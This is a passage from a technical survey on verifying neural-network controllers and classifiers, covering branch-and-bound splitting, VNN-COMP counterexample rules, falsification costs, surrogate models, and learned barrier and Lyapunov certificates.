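On safe problems, the choice of split determines how many parts the tool has to clear. It doesn't affect soundness, so the rule for choosing splits can be learned. Lu and Kumar (2019), in *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification*, trained a graph neural network to choose the splits and roughly halved both the number of branches and the time.

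A failed bound also produces a point that can guide this choice. Linear bound propagation ends with an inequality m(x) ≥ w·x + b, where w and b are known. Over an input box, the right-hand side is smallest at the corner that takes the lower end of each coordinate with a positive weight and the upper end of each coordinate with a negative weight. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (Ferrari, Müller and colleagues, 2022) runs the real network at this point to get an upper bound on the minimum of m. The search ends if the real margin is negative. If it is positive, the point is a spurious counterexample, meaning that the lower bound allows a violation there but the real network doesn't produce one.

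When the tool has split on neurons, this point may lie outside the part being examined, because the formula uses only the input box and ignores the signs chosen for those neurons. A violation at this point still refutes the specification, since the point belongs to the original input set.

*Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) uses the spurious counterexample to find the neuron most responsible for the failure. In the paper's example, two neurons affect the output equally. Neuron A has inputs in [−2, 18] and neuron B has inputs in [−4, 4]. At the spurious counterexample, A's input is 8 and B's is 0. The upper line for A gives 0.9 · 8 + 1.8 = 9, while the ReLU gives 8, so the error is 1. For B, the line gives 2 and the ReLU gives 0, so the error is 2. Splitting B removes the larger error, whereas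 a rule based on interval width would split A.

DRG-BaB multiplies this error by the size of the neuron's coefficient in the linear bound and splits the neuron with the highest product. It counts only errors in the upper line. α,β-CROWN can tune the lower line's slope, but the upper line is fixed for a given input range, so only a split can tighten it.

The rule was tested inside α,β-CROWN against BaBSR, which estimates how much each split would improve the bound, and FSB, which tries out promising splits before choosing one. The table gives the mean number of branches and the mean runtime.

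| Network | BaBSR | DRG-BaB | FSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 Deep | 1,699; 9.8 s | 8; 7.1 s | 6; 10.3 s |
| CIFAR-10 Wide | 33,533; 25.2 s | 52,884; 30.9 s | 19,768; 19.6 s |
| CIFAR-10 Base | 63,474; 40.7 s | 48,757; 29.4 s | 34,936; 26.1 s |
| MNIST ConvBig | 911; 8.5 s | 996; 9.6 s | 651; 8.4 s |

The drop from 1,699 branches to 8 comes from a few hard problems, since the median for BaBSR on that network is one branch. On the Wide network, DRG-BaB is faster at the median but slower on average, because it does badly on a few problems. FSB has the lowest mean runtime on three of the four networks.

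An ablation suggests that the spurious counterexample accounts for only part of the gain. When DRG-BaB measured the errors at the centre of the input box instead, the mean number of branches rose from 8 to 11 on the Deep network and from 52,884 to 79,847 on the Wide one. When it kept the spurious counterexample but replaced the linear bound's coefficients with the real network's gradient, the mean on the Deep network rose to 310,939. The real gradient ignores inactive neurons, even though these neurons may be making the bound loose.

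### When does a point count as a counterexample?

Computers round numbers when they evaluate a network, so a point very close to the limit may violate the specification in one program and satisfy it in another. VNN-COMP, the annual competition for network verifiers, needs a rule for such cases. It awards 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and none for an inconclusive result, and deducts 150 for a wrong answer. A tool that guesses therefore gains points on average only if it is right more than 15 times in 16.

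The competition's organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance. When tools disagree, the one that claims a violation has to supply a valid counterexample. So counterexamples are the main check on proofs, and a false proof can earn full points if no tool finds the violation.

Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the organisers ignored the outputs listed in counterexample files and recomputed them from the inputs. Earlier editions also accepted small violations of the constraints. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that this tolerance in effect enlarged the input set. One tool could therefore prove a property while another "refuted" it with an input just outside the permitted range, and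 both could count as correct.

The 2026 rules require the input to satisfy its constraints exactly, and a fixed software version recomputes the output. If that output violates the specification exactly, the counterexample is valid and overrides a competing proof. If the output falls short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but other tools that reported a proof are not penalized. For example, this applies to a computed position of 0.49995 when the limit is 0.5. Fixing the software version makes the verdict reproducible, but the software rounds, so its result may differ from that of exact arithmetic.

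α,β-CROWN won in both years. In 2026 Vibecheck came second and PyRAT third among 13 listed tools, while in 2025 NeuralSAT was second and PyRAT third. The tenth-placed tool in 2026, ACT, has another use for simulated points: it compares them with its own computed bounds. A value outside the bounds reveals a bug in the verifier, even if the specification holds.

### Unrolling a control loop

These methods apply to a neural feedback loop if we write the state after T steps as a single function of the initial state. This function contains T copies of the controller and T copies of the plant, and its margin is L minus the final position. If the limit L applies at every step, the margin is instead the smallest of the T margins. Disturbances add inputs at each step. The VNN-COMP problem format originally could not express a property that applies the same network several times, which was one of the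 gaps that led to version 2.0 in 2026.

The branch-and-bound loop of Bunel and colleagues works for any function that a tool can bound, but its completeness guarantee changes. For a ReLU network, splitting until the sign of every neuron's input is fixed leaves a linear problem, which a solver can settle exactly. A nonlinear plant stays nonlinear after these splits, so the tool also has to split the states or the plant's nonlinear terms.

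An unrolled control loop has far fewer inputs than an image classifier. The unicycle from the first section has 25,000 neurons when unrolled (500 hidden neurons over 50 steps) but only four initial state variables. Bunel and colleagues find that splitting inputs works well when there are few of them, and that splitting neurons works better for large convolutional networks. One input split can sometimes replace many neuron splits, as the split at zero did in the scalar loop that halves its state. The gains reported for ABONN, Oliva and DRG-BaB all come from splitting neurons in image classifiers, so they may not carry over to control loops.

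Attacks become less reliable as T grows, because the gradient of the final state is a product of T factors, one per step. In the halving loop it is 0.5^T, or about 10⁻¹⁵ after 50 steps. An attack can rescale a small gradient but not one that is exactly zero, as it may be if the controller saturates. In a loop that amplifies differences, the gradient is large but valid only over a tiny region. For example, a two-neuron controller can produce the loop x⁺ = 1 − 2|x|. After ten steps, the final state as a function of the initial state is a zigzag of 1,024 straight pieces, each about 0.002 wide. An attack would still succeed here because every piece covers the whole range, but if the peaks had different heights, it would usually climb a nearby one and miss the highest.

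Amplification also makes simulated violations less trustworthy. If a loop doubles small differences at every step, a rounding error of 10⁻¹⁶ grows to about 0.1 after 50 steps. A tool can confirm a violation in such a loop by running sound reachability analysis from a tiny box around the starting point and checking that the whole resulting set is unsafe.

The relaxation weakens too, because the computed sets grow and more neurons have input ranges that extend to both sides of zero (see the first section). Ferrari and colleagues note that each split helps less when there are more such neurons. In the halving loop, if we use linear bounds with slope 0.5 and compute a new interval after every step, the interval is 58 times too wide after ten steps. As the horizon grows, the attack may fall further short of the true extreme while the bound overshoots it by more, leaving more requirements undecided.

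Some tools shorten the problem by restarting the analysis partway through from an outer approximation of the reachable states. The upper bounds remain sound, but a simulation from the new set no longer proves a violation by itself, because it may start from a state the system cannot reach. In the halving loop, the linear bounds give [−0.75, 0.75] after one step. A simulation restarted from 0.7 reaches 0.35 and seems to violate a limit of 0.3 at the second step. But the loop can be at 0.7 after one step only if it started at 1.4, which is outside the initial set, and the true maximum at the second step is 0.25.

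## When does it pay to search for a counterexample before attempting a proof?

Many tools simulate the system to look for a violation before they attempt a proof, a stage called falsification. If a simulation violates the specification, there is no point in trying to prove it. If none does within the time budget, the tool moves on to sound verification, which is the only stage that can show the system is safe. In the ARCH-COMP competition, for example, CORA simulates random runs, checks any violating run with reachability analysis, and tries to prove the specification if no run violates it (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*).

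### The cost condition

Let f be the cost of the search, v the cost of verification and q the chance that the search finds a violation. Verifying straight away costs v. Searching first costs f + (1 − q)v on average, because verification still has to run whenever the search fails. The search therefore pays when

f < qv.

If the search takes 60 seconds and verification takes an hour, searching first saves time on average when the search has more than a 1 in 60 chance of finding a violation. That chance is the probability that the system is unsafe multiplied by the probability that the search finds a violation in an unsafe system. If one system in ten is unsafe and the search succeeds on half of those, the chance is 1 in 20, and the 60-second search saves an average of 180 seconds of verification.

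The relevant v is the time the verifier would have spent on the systems where the search succeeds, all of which are unsafe. A tool that only computes outer approximations can prove a violation only when a whole computed set lies in the unsafe region. It may keep splitting cells until its time limit without finding such a set, in which case v is the full time limit. A verifier that runs its own attacks (see the previous section) may find the violation in seconds, so a separate search would save little time.

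The same reasoning gives a stopping time. It is worth searching for another second as long as the chance of success in that second is above 1/v, with v in seconds. Suppose 30% of systems are unsafe and the search needs ten seconds on average to find a violation in one of them, with the same chance of success in every second. After t seconds without success, the chance per second is

(1/10) · 0.3e^(−t/10) / (0.3e^(−t/10) + 0.7).

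This falls below 1/3,600 after about 50 seconds, so the search should stop then if verification takes an hour. If verification takes a minute, the search should stop after about 8 seconds.

An early experiment shows how much v matters. Das and Mohalik (2021), in *Fast Falsification of Neural Networks using Property Directed Testing*, searched for violations in ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions. They tested the networks without simulating the aircraft. Their tool, FFN, uses the property to choose an output to maximise or minimise. For example, if the property says that the "clear of conflict" score must not be the highest, FFN looks for inputs that maximise that score. It tries 150 random inputs, keeps the best ones, and shrinks the range of one randomly chosen input variable to exclude the rest. It repeats this until it finds a violation, the ranges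 become tiny, or 60 seconds have passed.

The comparison with NNENUM, a complete verifier, covers 186 pairs of network and property. NNENUM found 51 of them unsafe, and FFN found violations in all 51. On 43 of these, FFN succeeded in more than 90 of 100 repeated runs. The published times for those 43 add up to 42 seconds for FFN and 204 seconds for NNENUM.

Das and Mohalik conclude that searching first can drastically reduce the total verification time. Their figures don't support this for NNENUM. FFN took 4.5 hours to run all 450 combinations of network and property, or 36 seconds each, because it keeps searching when there is nothing to find. NNENUM needed less than 5 seconds on average for the 43 violations, so v is about 5 seconds and a 36-second search can't save time even if q is 1. A much shorter search could have saved time, since FFN's average time was below 0.1 seconds on 33 of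 the 43. A limit of 0.1 seconds would have added at most 19 seconds of searching over the 186 pairs and saved up to 72 seconds of NNENUM's time.

### Searching with a robustness value

A control loop usually has to satisfy requirements over time, such as "stay below the limit for ten seconds" or "reach the goal within five seconds". Engineers write these requirements as formulas in a temporal logic, most often signal temporal logic. The robustness value measures how far a trajectory is from violating such a formula, extending the previous section's safety margin to requirements over time.

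| Requirement | Robustness |
|---|---|
| x < L at time t | L − x(t) |
| both A and B | the smaller of the two values |
| A or B | the larger of the two values |
| A at every time in an interval | the smallest value over the interval |
| A at some time in an interval | the largest value over the interval |

Negative robustness means a violation, just as a negative margin does. One ARCH-COMP benchmark is a pendulum whose angle θ must stay between 0 and 1 from 0.5 to 1 second after the start. The robustness of a run is the smallest value of min(θ(t), 1 − θ(t)) over that half second. A run in which the angle stays between 0.6 and 0.97 has robustness 0.03, and a run that reaches 1.02 has robustness −0.02.

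A falsifier searches for a trajectory with negative robustness. It chooses a starting state and any external inputs, simulates the loop, computes the robustness and uses the result to choose the next simulation. S-TaLiRo and Breach are well-known falsifiers. The optimiser uses only inputs and robustness values, so the controller can be of any kind. For example, *Architectural Transformations and Emerging Verification Demands in AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Yusuf and Gaaloul, 2025) applies S-TaLiRo to eight systems, each with a conventional controller in one version and a learned controller in the other.

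*Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues, 2024) reviews the optimisers used for falsification. Simulated annealing moves to a nearby input if it lowers the robustness, and sometimes accepts one that raises it to escape a local minimum. The cross-entropy method draws a batch of inputs and shifts its sampling distribution towards those with the lowest robustness. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model of robustness as a function of the input and uses it to pick the next input to simulate.

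The review notes that these methods can do much worse on requirements with several parts. One reason is that robustness is the minimum of the parts' margins, so it reflects only the smallest one. Suppose a car must keep a distance of at least 10 metres and an acceleration below 3 m/s². If the distance margin is typically 40 metres and the acceleration margin is 1 m/s², the robustness is 1, and the optimiser gets no information about distance until the distance margin drops below 1 metre. Rescaling the two margins helps, but someone has to choose the scales.

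Elimelech and colleagues mainly contribute a method for controllers with rich sensor input. Sensor readings depend on where the car is, so a falsifier can't choose them freely. The method searches over environments instead. An environment describes everything outside the car that can affect it, such as the obstacles. The method makes a small change to an environment it has already tried and updates the car's trajectory by partial simulation. If a moved obstacle first affects the car eight seconds into a ten-second run, only the last two seconds need simulating again. A motion-planning algorithm from robotics decides which environment to change next. In tests on a car with a neural controller that avoids obstacles, they report better performance than the alternatives. Partial simulation lowers f in the cost condition.

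### Why violations on a learned model need replaying

When the simulator is slow, a falsifier can search a fast learned copy of the system. In *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Kundu, Gon and Ray (2025) present FlexiFal, a tool that does this in four steps.

1. Simulate the system from random starting states with random inputs, and record the trajectories.
2. Train a ReLU network to predict the state from the starting state, the inputs and the time.
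3. Use attacks and network verifiers to find an input for which the network predicts an unsafe state.
4. Run that input on the original system. If the system stays safe, add a constraint that excludes the input and return to step 3.

Step 4 is necessary because the learned network is only approximate. If the limit is 0.5, the network may predict 0.52 for an input that takes the real simulator only to 0.48. An optimiser makes such errors more likely to matter because it looks for inputs with the most extreme predictions, which often include those where the network is most wrong. If the replay reproduces the violation, the result is as trustworthy as the simulator, regardless of the network's accuracy.

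The network can also fail to predict violations that occur in the original system. Without a bound on the prediction error, proving that the network never predicts an unsafe state does not prove that the system is safe.

Kundu and colleagues report that FlexiFal finds violations that are otherwise hard to find. They acknowledge that building the network takes considerable computation. All of that computation counts toward f. They choose the network's size by trial and error, based on how often each candidate leads to a violation on a fixed set of test problems, so success rates on those problems would overstate how well the method does on a new system. For searches that need less computation, they offer a decision tree as an alternative to the network and report promising results with it on the ARCH-COMP 2024 falsification benchmarks.

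### Using reachable sets to direct the simulations

The order can also be reversed, with sound bounds computed first to narrow the search for a counterexample. *RampoNN*, by Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry (2025), applies this to control software with many branches. A program with k possible paths per control cycle has k^H possible path sequences over H cycles, which is 59,049 for three paths and ten cycles.

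The tool groups these sequences and bounds the robustness of each group. If the bounds are [0.2, 0.9], every trajectory in the group is safe, so the tool discards it. If they are [−0.3, 0.5], the group may contain a violation. If they are [−0.4, −0.1], every trajectory would violate the requirement, but simulation still has to show that the program can produce one of them, because the group may include sequences that never occur. The tool ranks the remaining groups by how likely they seem to contain a violation, and a falsifier searches them.

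Tsujio and colleagues tested a water tank and an engine controller, and report an acceleration of up to 98.27% in finding violations. If this is a reduction in time, the search was about 58 times faster in the best case. The neural network in these tests models the physical system, while the controller is ordinary software. In principle, the approach would also work for neural feedback loops, with cells of initial states in place of groups of program paths.

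The discarded groups are guaranteed to be safe only if the error of the learned physical model stays within an assumed bound. If the bound is too small, the tool may discard a group that contains a real violation, and the falsifier will never search it. Bounding a group saves computation on average when it takes less computation than the probability of discarding the group times the computation needed to search it.

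### Which ARCH-COMP problems does each stage settle?

The 2026 competition used 12 benchmarks, some with several controllers or specifications. The table shows result counts and total published times for three tools. CROWN-Reach extends α,β-CROWN to control loops, and JuliaReach encloses the plant's trajectories with polynomials and error intervals.

| Tool | Proved | Falsified | Unresolved | Time for proofs | Time for falsifications |
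|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | 14 | 7 | 2 | 712 s | 13 s |
| CROWN-Reach | 14 | 7 | 1 | 3,724 s | 8 s |
| JuliaReach | 11 | 4 | 2 | 917 s | 2 s |

The tools were run on different sets of problems. One of CORA's proofs, for a cart balancing a pole, covers only an initial set 40% as wide as the original in each of four dimensions, which is under 3% of the original volume.

CORA and CROWN-Reach falsify the same seven problems, each within seven seconds. Nearly a third of the problems are therefore unsafe and quick to falsify, which favours starting with a short search. A long search would often waste time, because half of CROWN-Reach's proofs took less than 4 seconds. However, one proof, for the quadrotor, took 3,466 of the tool's 3,724 seconds.

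The violations in these benchmarks are also unusually easy to find. CROWN-Reach falsifies a double pendulum from the corner of the starting set where all four variables have their highest permitted values, and JuliaReach falsifies the airplane from the same kind of corner, with a violation within seven control periods. The results therefore provide little evidence of how well a search finds rare violations.

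### When the counterexample is wrong

A simulated violation can come from numerical error. Take a frictionless oscillator with x′ = y and y′ = −x, starting at x = 1 and y = 0. Its position never exceeds 1. Forward Euler integration replaces the equations with

x⁺ = x + hy, y⁺ = y − hx,

which multiplies the distance from the origin by √(1 + h²) at every step. With h = 0.1, the simulated position is about 1.37 after one full swing, so the simulation violates a limit of 1.2 that the real oscillator respects. Other integration methods damp the motion and can hide a real violation.

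CORA and JuliaReach check that a simulated violation is real by computing a sound enclosure around the violating run. If the whole enclosure is unsafe at some time, then so is the exact trajectory. This proves the violation for the model in use, which may still differ from the one in the specification. ARCH-COMP also defines discrete-time versions of its benchmarks, using forward Euler. A real violation in the discrete model may not occur in the continuous one.

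The pendulum benchmark specifies a controller that updates its output every 0.05 seconds and holds it constant in between. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all prove this loop safe. A fourth tool, immrax, assumes that the controller acts continuously, and a simulation of that loop from the upper corner of the initial set violates the requirement. Both results can be right because they concern different loops, so immrax's counterexample doesn't refute the safety of the benchmark as specified.

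Reported results can also contain errors. For a benchmark on controlling the attitude (orientation) of a rigid body, immrax's result appears as "falsified" in its results table but as verified in the text. The other three tools prove the benchmark safe. ARCH-COMP's separate category for falsification tools includes an effort to validate submitted results (Khandait, 2025, in *ARCH-COMP 2025*).

### What does a failed search establish?

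A search that finds no counterexample does not show that the requirement holds, and it does not help with the proof that has to follow. In the spacecraft docking benchmark, simulations suggest that the controller is safe, but CORA's reachable set grows out of control, and JuliaReach succeeds only after halving the range of initial velocities, so Sasaki and colleagues list the full problem as unknown. JuliaReach's simulations of the quadrotor also looked safe, but JuliaReach did not produce a proof. CORA proved the full quadrotor problem in 33 seconds, although no tool had settled the quadrotor in the comparison in the first section.

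It is tempting to turn a large search effort into a probability of safety. Suppose a fraction p of systems is unsafe and the search finds a violation in a fraction d of those. After a failed search, the chance that the system is unsafe is

p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p).

Let p be the probability that a network has a violation, and d the probability that the search finds a violation if there is one. With p = 0.3, a network that passes the search still has a 4% chance of having a violation if d is 0.9, and an 18% chance if d is 0.5. The number of simulations doesn't determine either p or d. A benchmark can supply an estimate of d, but only for violations like those in the benchmark. The estimate varies even within ACAS Xu, where 8 of the 51 known violations were each missed in at least a tenth of FFN's runs. A run that misses a violation produces the same output as a run on a safe network.

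Independent random simulations give a statistical estimate of the share of starting states that lead to a violation. An optimiser's simulations don't give one directly, because each depends on earlier results. Ten thousand of them may cluster around one local minimum and leave most of the initial set untested.

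## Can samples propose a model or certificate that a sound check then confirms?

A verifier can't use the result of a failed search. Simulations are more useful when a tool fits an object to them, such as a simple model of the controller or a plan for the robot, and then proves that the object has some property at every state. The final claim isn't about the samples, so bad samples can prevent a proof but can't make a successful one wrong, as with simulation-guided splitting.

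Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2022), in *ReachLipBnB*, use simulated trajectories to choose the shape of an outer approximation. They apply principal component analysis to find the main directions in which the simulated states spread, then compute a sound bound on the reachable set in each direction. Suppose the true set is a rectangle 2 long and 0.2 wide, tilted by 45 degrees. The smallest axis-aligned box around it has about six times its area, while bounds along the rectangle's own sides fit exactly.

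### Polynomial models of a controller

Dutta, Chen and Sankaranarayanan (2019), in *Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Systems Using Regressive Polynomial Rule Inference*, fit a polynomial to input-output samples of the network by regression, then rigorously bound the difference between the polynomial and the network. They use a polynomial because reachability tools can combine it symbolically with the plant's equations, which preserves the dependence of the control on the state. They tested this approach, which is part of the Sherlock tool, on benchmarks with 2 to 17 state variables.

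Regression makes the gap small at the samples but gives no bound between them. One way to get such a bound uses Lipschitz constants. A function has Lipschitz constant L if its output changes by at most L times the distance between two inputs. Let the network π and the polynomial p have constants L_π and L_p, and evaluate both on a grid. Let r be the covering radius, so that every state x in the region lies within r of some grid point g. Then

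|π(x) − p(x)| ≤ |π(x) − π(g)| + |π(g) − p(g)| + |p(g) − p(x)| ≤ E + (L_π + L_p) r,

where E is the largest error on the grid. If E is 0.03, the constants add up to 4 and r is 0.01, the bound is 0.03 + 0.04 = 0.07.

More than half of this bound comes from the spacing between grid points. Halving the spacing would lower it to 0.05 but require 2ⁿ times as many points in n dimensions.

The tool then replaces the network with p(x) + d, where d is a disturbance that can take any value between −0.07 and 0.07 at each step. The network's output always equals p(x) + d for some permitted value of d, so a sound reach tube for the new loop also contains every trajectory of the original loop.

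In the scalar loop that halves its state, suppose the fit is p(x) = −0.5x and the proved error bound is 0.07, so the loop becomes x⁺ = 0.5x + d with |d| ≤ 0.07. Starting from [−1, 1], the half-width of the computed set is 0.57 after one step and 0.17 after five. The true half-width after five steps is 0.03, while interval bounds gave 7.6. The computed half-width never falls below 0.14, because at that width the error term adds as much as the halving removes. This model is therefore enough to prove that the loop reaches [−0.2, 0.2] but not [−0.1, 0.1]. The error bound also holds only in the region that the grid covers, so a tube that leaves this region needs a new fit.

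*ReachNN* (2019) approximates the network with Bernstein polynomials, whose coefficients come directly from the network's values at evenly spaced points. For a function on [0, 1] with Lipschitz constant L, the Bernstein polynomial of degree k has an error of at most L/(2√k). With L = 2, guaranteeing an error of at most 0.07 from this bound takes a degree of about 200. ReachNN has an advance bound of this kind, but its second method, which uses adaptive sampling and the Lipschitz constants of the network and the polynomial, is more accurate in practice. ReachNN approximated networks at least as well as Sherlock and Verisig, another verification tool, but took longer. It can also handle networks that mix different activation functions.

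In *Neural Abstractions*, Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe apply the same idea to the plant by fitting a neural network to its equations and formally certifying a bound on the error.

### When the error bound covers only the grid points

It is easy to leave out the term for the space between grid points. Ajeyemi, Jafarpour and Dall'Anese (2025), in *Neural Network-assisted Interval Reachability for Systems with Control Barrier Function-Based Safe Controllers*, study a safety filter that makes the smallest change to a controller's output that keeps a robot away from an obstacle. The filter has to solve an optimisation problem at every state, which makes reachability analysis difficult. They train a network to imitate it, compute the network's reach tube, and widen the tube by

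ℓM (e^{ct} − 1)/c.

Here M bounds the difference between the network and the filter, ℓ measures how strongly the control affects the plant, and c is the rate at which nearby trajectories separate, which this simplified formula treats as constant. With ℓ = 1 and M = 0.19, the added width never exceeds 0.19 if c = −1, but reaches about 4,200 after ten seconds if c = 1.

The theorem needs an error bound M that holds over the whole region. In the first experiment, Ajeyemi and colleagues set M to 0.19, the largest error on a training grid of 99,472 points, and report no added term for error between the points. If the grid covers the 8-by-6 region used in the analysis, its points are about 0.02 apart, so the missing term is about 0.01 times the sum of the two Lipschitz constants. A sum of 10 would raise M to about 0.3. They also use Euler integration without reporting a bound on its error. The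 published result therefore depends on the error between grid points and the integration error both being small enough, although the paper describes it as rigorous verification.

### Learning barrier and Lyapunov functions

A reach tube covers a finite horizon, while a certificate function can cover all future time. Write one step of the loop as x⁺ = F(x). A barrier function h proves that the loop is safe if it meets three conditions:

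1. h(x) ≥ 0 at every initial state.
2. h(x) < 0 at every unsafe state.
3. Whenever h(x) ≥ 0, also h(F(x)) ≥ 0.

The trajectory starts with h ≥ 0 and every step preserves this, so it never reaches an unsafe state. In continuous time, the third condition becomes ∇h(x)·x′ + α(h(x)) ≥ 0, where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. A *control* barrier function only requires that some available control satisfies this inequality at each state. Ajeyemi and colleagues' safety filter chooses such a control.

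A Lyapunov function V proves that trajectories converge, for example to the origin. It is zero at the origin, and every other state x satisfies V(x) > 0 and V(F(x)) < V(x). If V and F are continuous and these conditions hold on a region, every trajectory that starts in a closed, bounded set {V ≤ k} inside the region converges to the origin.

*Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) describes how to find such functions with counterexample-guided inductive synthesis. A learner trains a network to meet the conditions at sampled states. A verifier then searches the whole region for a state that violates them, typically with an SMT solver, which determines whether a logical formula has a solution. If the verifier finds one, the learner adds that state to the training set and retrains the network. If the verifier proves that none exists, the network is a certificate.

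For example, take the plant x⁺ = x + u with a controller that overcorrects, u = −1.9x, so that x⁺ = −0.9x. The initial set is [−0.2, 1], and states at or below −1.1 are unsafe. Let h(x) = (x − a)(b − x), which is nonnegative exactly on [a, b].

Suppose the learner checks the third condition only at −0.2, 0 and 0.5, which move to 0.18, 0 and −0.45. It may then propose the interval [−0.5, 1.05]. The verifier returns the counterexample x = 1, which moves to −0.9, outside the interval. Both states are safe, so this refutes the proposed certificate but not the safety of the loop. After adding x = 1 to its samples, the learner might propose [−1, 1.05]. One step maps this interval to [−0.945, 0.9], which lies inside it, so the verifier can confirm the third condition, and the loop is safe for all time.

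The tool FOSSIL implements this method. *Neural Proofs* reports that the method works on many kinds of problem and describes this as surprising, given how imprecise the learner is. The learner can be any program, because soundness depends only on the verifier. In *LLM2Cert* (2026), a large language model proposes certificates, and SMT solvers and the Lean proof assistant verify them. Verifiers can also use linear bounds like those in the first section, as in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025).

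*Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) stresses that training on samples has to be followed by verification over the whole state space. In *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners*, Nath, Yin and Chou (2025) tested an unverified neural control barrier function as a safety filter for a simulated unicycle. Its training enforced the barrier conditions only at sampled states, and 46.4% of 1,000 runs stayed safe. This was a baseline on one task in a paper proposing a different method, so it doesn't show how often such filters fail in general.

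### Why the learner may never find a certificate

When the verifier accepts a certificate, the conditions hold at every state it covered, for the model it used. But the verifier may never accept one. No barrier function exists if the loop is unsafe. Even if the loop is safe, the chosen type of network may be unable to represent a suitable function, or the verifier may be unable to prove that a correct one works. Akinwande and colleagues note in the FABRIC paper that computing certificates is often hard in practice.

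The process can also continue forever when a suitable function exists, because each counterexample adds only one state out of infinitely many. Suppose every state below −0.9 is unsafe in the example above. Then only the interval [−0.9, 1] works. A learner that proposes an upper end of 1.01, then 1.001, then 1.0001 gets a new counterexample each time.

Requiring a margin m > 0 prevents this. Each condition requires a quantity q(x) to be positive, and the learner must achieve q ≥ m at every sample. If q has a Lipschitz constant of at most L for every candidate, any state with q ≤ 0 is at least m/L away from all earlier samples. A bounded region can hold only finitely many states this far apart, so eventually the verifier finds no violation or the learner can't fit its samples. With m = 0.04 and L = 4, counterexamples are at least 0.01 apart. The interval [−1, 1] can hold 201 of them and [−1,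 1]⁴ about 1.6 billion, so termination is guaranteed but may take far too long.

The margin also rules out certificates that only just work, such as [−0.9, 1]. The decrease in a Lyapunov function V shrinks to zero near the origin, so no fixed margin can hold there. A tool can leave out a small neighbourhood of the origin, but it then needs a separate argument for behaviour inside it.

### Checking plans from a generative model

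Some robots get their plans from diffusion models or vision-language models with millions of parameters. Nath and colleagues put the limit for verifying neural controllers by reachability analysis at a few hundred neurons. Their method, SaGe-MP, avoids verifying the planner:

1. Sample a plan, which is a sequence of states for the robot to follow.
2. Compute a reach tube for a small neural controller (at most 100 neurons) that tracks this fixed plan, covering all initial states in a given set and all disturbances up to a given size.
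3. Store the plan if the tube avoids every obstacle and ends in the goal region. Otherwise discard it.
4. At run time, ask the planner for a new plan, then follow the stored plan closest to it.

The robot follows only plans that have passed the check, so its safety doesn't depend on the planner or on which samples were drawn. The samples affect how closely the robot imitates the planner, and the guarantee on that is probabilistic. Suppose a fraction p of the planner's samples are close enough to the new plan and would pass the check. After C independent draws, the library contains at least one of them with probability at least 1 − e^{−pC}. For p = 0.05, 60 draws give a probability of at least 95%. The theorem assumes a plant without disturbances, and p is usually unknown.

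For a simulated planar quadcopter, Nath and colleagues drew 126 plans from a diffusion model. Executing the plans directly was safe in 78.5% of cases, and using the tracking controller raised this to 94.4%. When a vision-language model planned for a unicycle, only 16% of 50 tracked plans were safe. The stored plans are proved safe in the model, but the proof does not show how many other plans the tool discarded.

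Computing a tube took 101 seconds for the unicycle and 2,153 seconds for a quadcopter with 12 state variables, both over 100 steps, so the tool has to build its library in advance. The tubes don't depend on the obstacles, so a precomputed set can be rechecked against new obstacles, which took about 0.12 seconds for a planar quadcopter.

In another test, a quadcopter collided in seven of a million simulations, and the reach tube overlapped the obstacle. The seven simulations prove that collisions occur. The overlap alone is inconclusive, although Nath and colleagues argue that the tube immediately certifies a potential collision. A test with only 100,000 simulations would have found no collisions about half the time.

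### Scoring sampled plans by their reachable sets

Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning*, compute reachable sets fast enough to use them while the robot is moving. Their planner samples many action sequences, chooses the one with the lowest cost, carries out its first few actions and plans again. Each sequence has the cost

task cost + K · max(0, −G(R)),

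where R is the sequence of certified reachable sets, G is negative if these sets violate the safety requirement, and K sets the size of the penalty. On a robot arm pushing a T-shaped block, the planner ran at about 10 Hz.

A penalty discourages unsafe plans but doesn't exclude them. With K = 100, a sequence with G = −0.02 has a penalty of 2, so the planner will choose it over a safe detour whose task cost is 3 higher. To guarantee safety, the planner would have to reject every sequence with negative G and have a proven fallback for when none passes. The certified sets also apply only to the learned model of the dynamics. Shen and Chou suggest adding bounds on the model's error, for example from calibration data.

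For six coupled quadrotors with 72 state variables in total, the computed sets averaged 1.37 times the width in position of the sampled hull from 100,000 simulations. Computing the sets took 0.20 seconds, and the simulations took 2.25 seconds. On a ten-joint arm, the computed vertical range of the arm's tip was 1.23 without splitting and 0.90 with 512 cells, compared with 0.63 in the simulations.

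Longer horizons remain difficult. For a quadrotor with a neural controller, the median volume of the computed set was 1.9 times the sampled volume at the standard horizon and 18.6 times at five times that horizon. These figures exclude runs in which the computed set became infinite, which happened in 42% of the long-horizon runs. Splitting each initial set into eight cells reduced the ratio at the longest horizon to 6.2 and the share of infinite sets to 24%.

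### How FABRIC certifies inner approximations

FABRIC combines forward analysis from the initial set with backward analysis from the goal or the unsafe set. To prove that the loop reaches its goal, the tool computes an outer approximation of the states the loop can be in after, say, 47 of 50 steps. It then checks that this set lies inside an inner approximation from the backward analysis, which contains only states from which the loop is certain to reach the goal in the remaining three steps. If the inner approximation included even one state without that guarantee, it could invalidate the proof.

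Akinwande and colleagues use samples to propose an inner approximation of the states that can reach the target. They first compute an outer approximation of these states and fill it with evenly spread points. A point is positive if its next state is in the target for every permitted disturbance, and negative otherwise. Their method CRISP then finds a large box inside the convex hull of the positive points, while CLEAN finds a large box that contains no negative points. Neither box is safe to use yet, because either may contain negative states that no sample hit.

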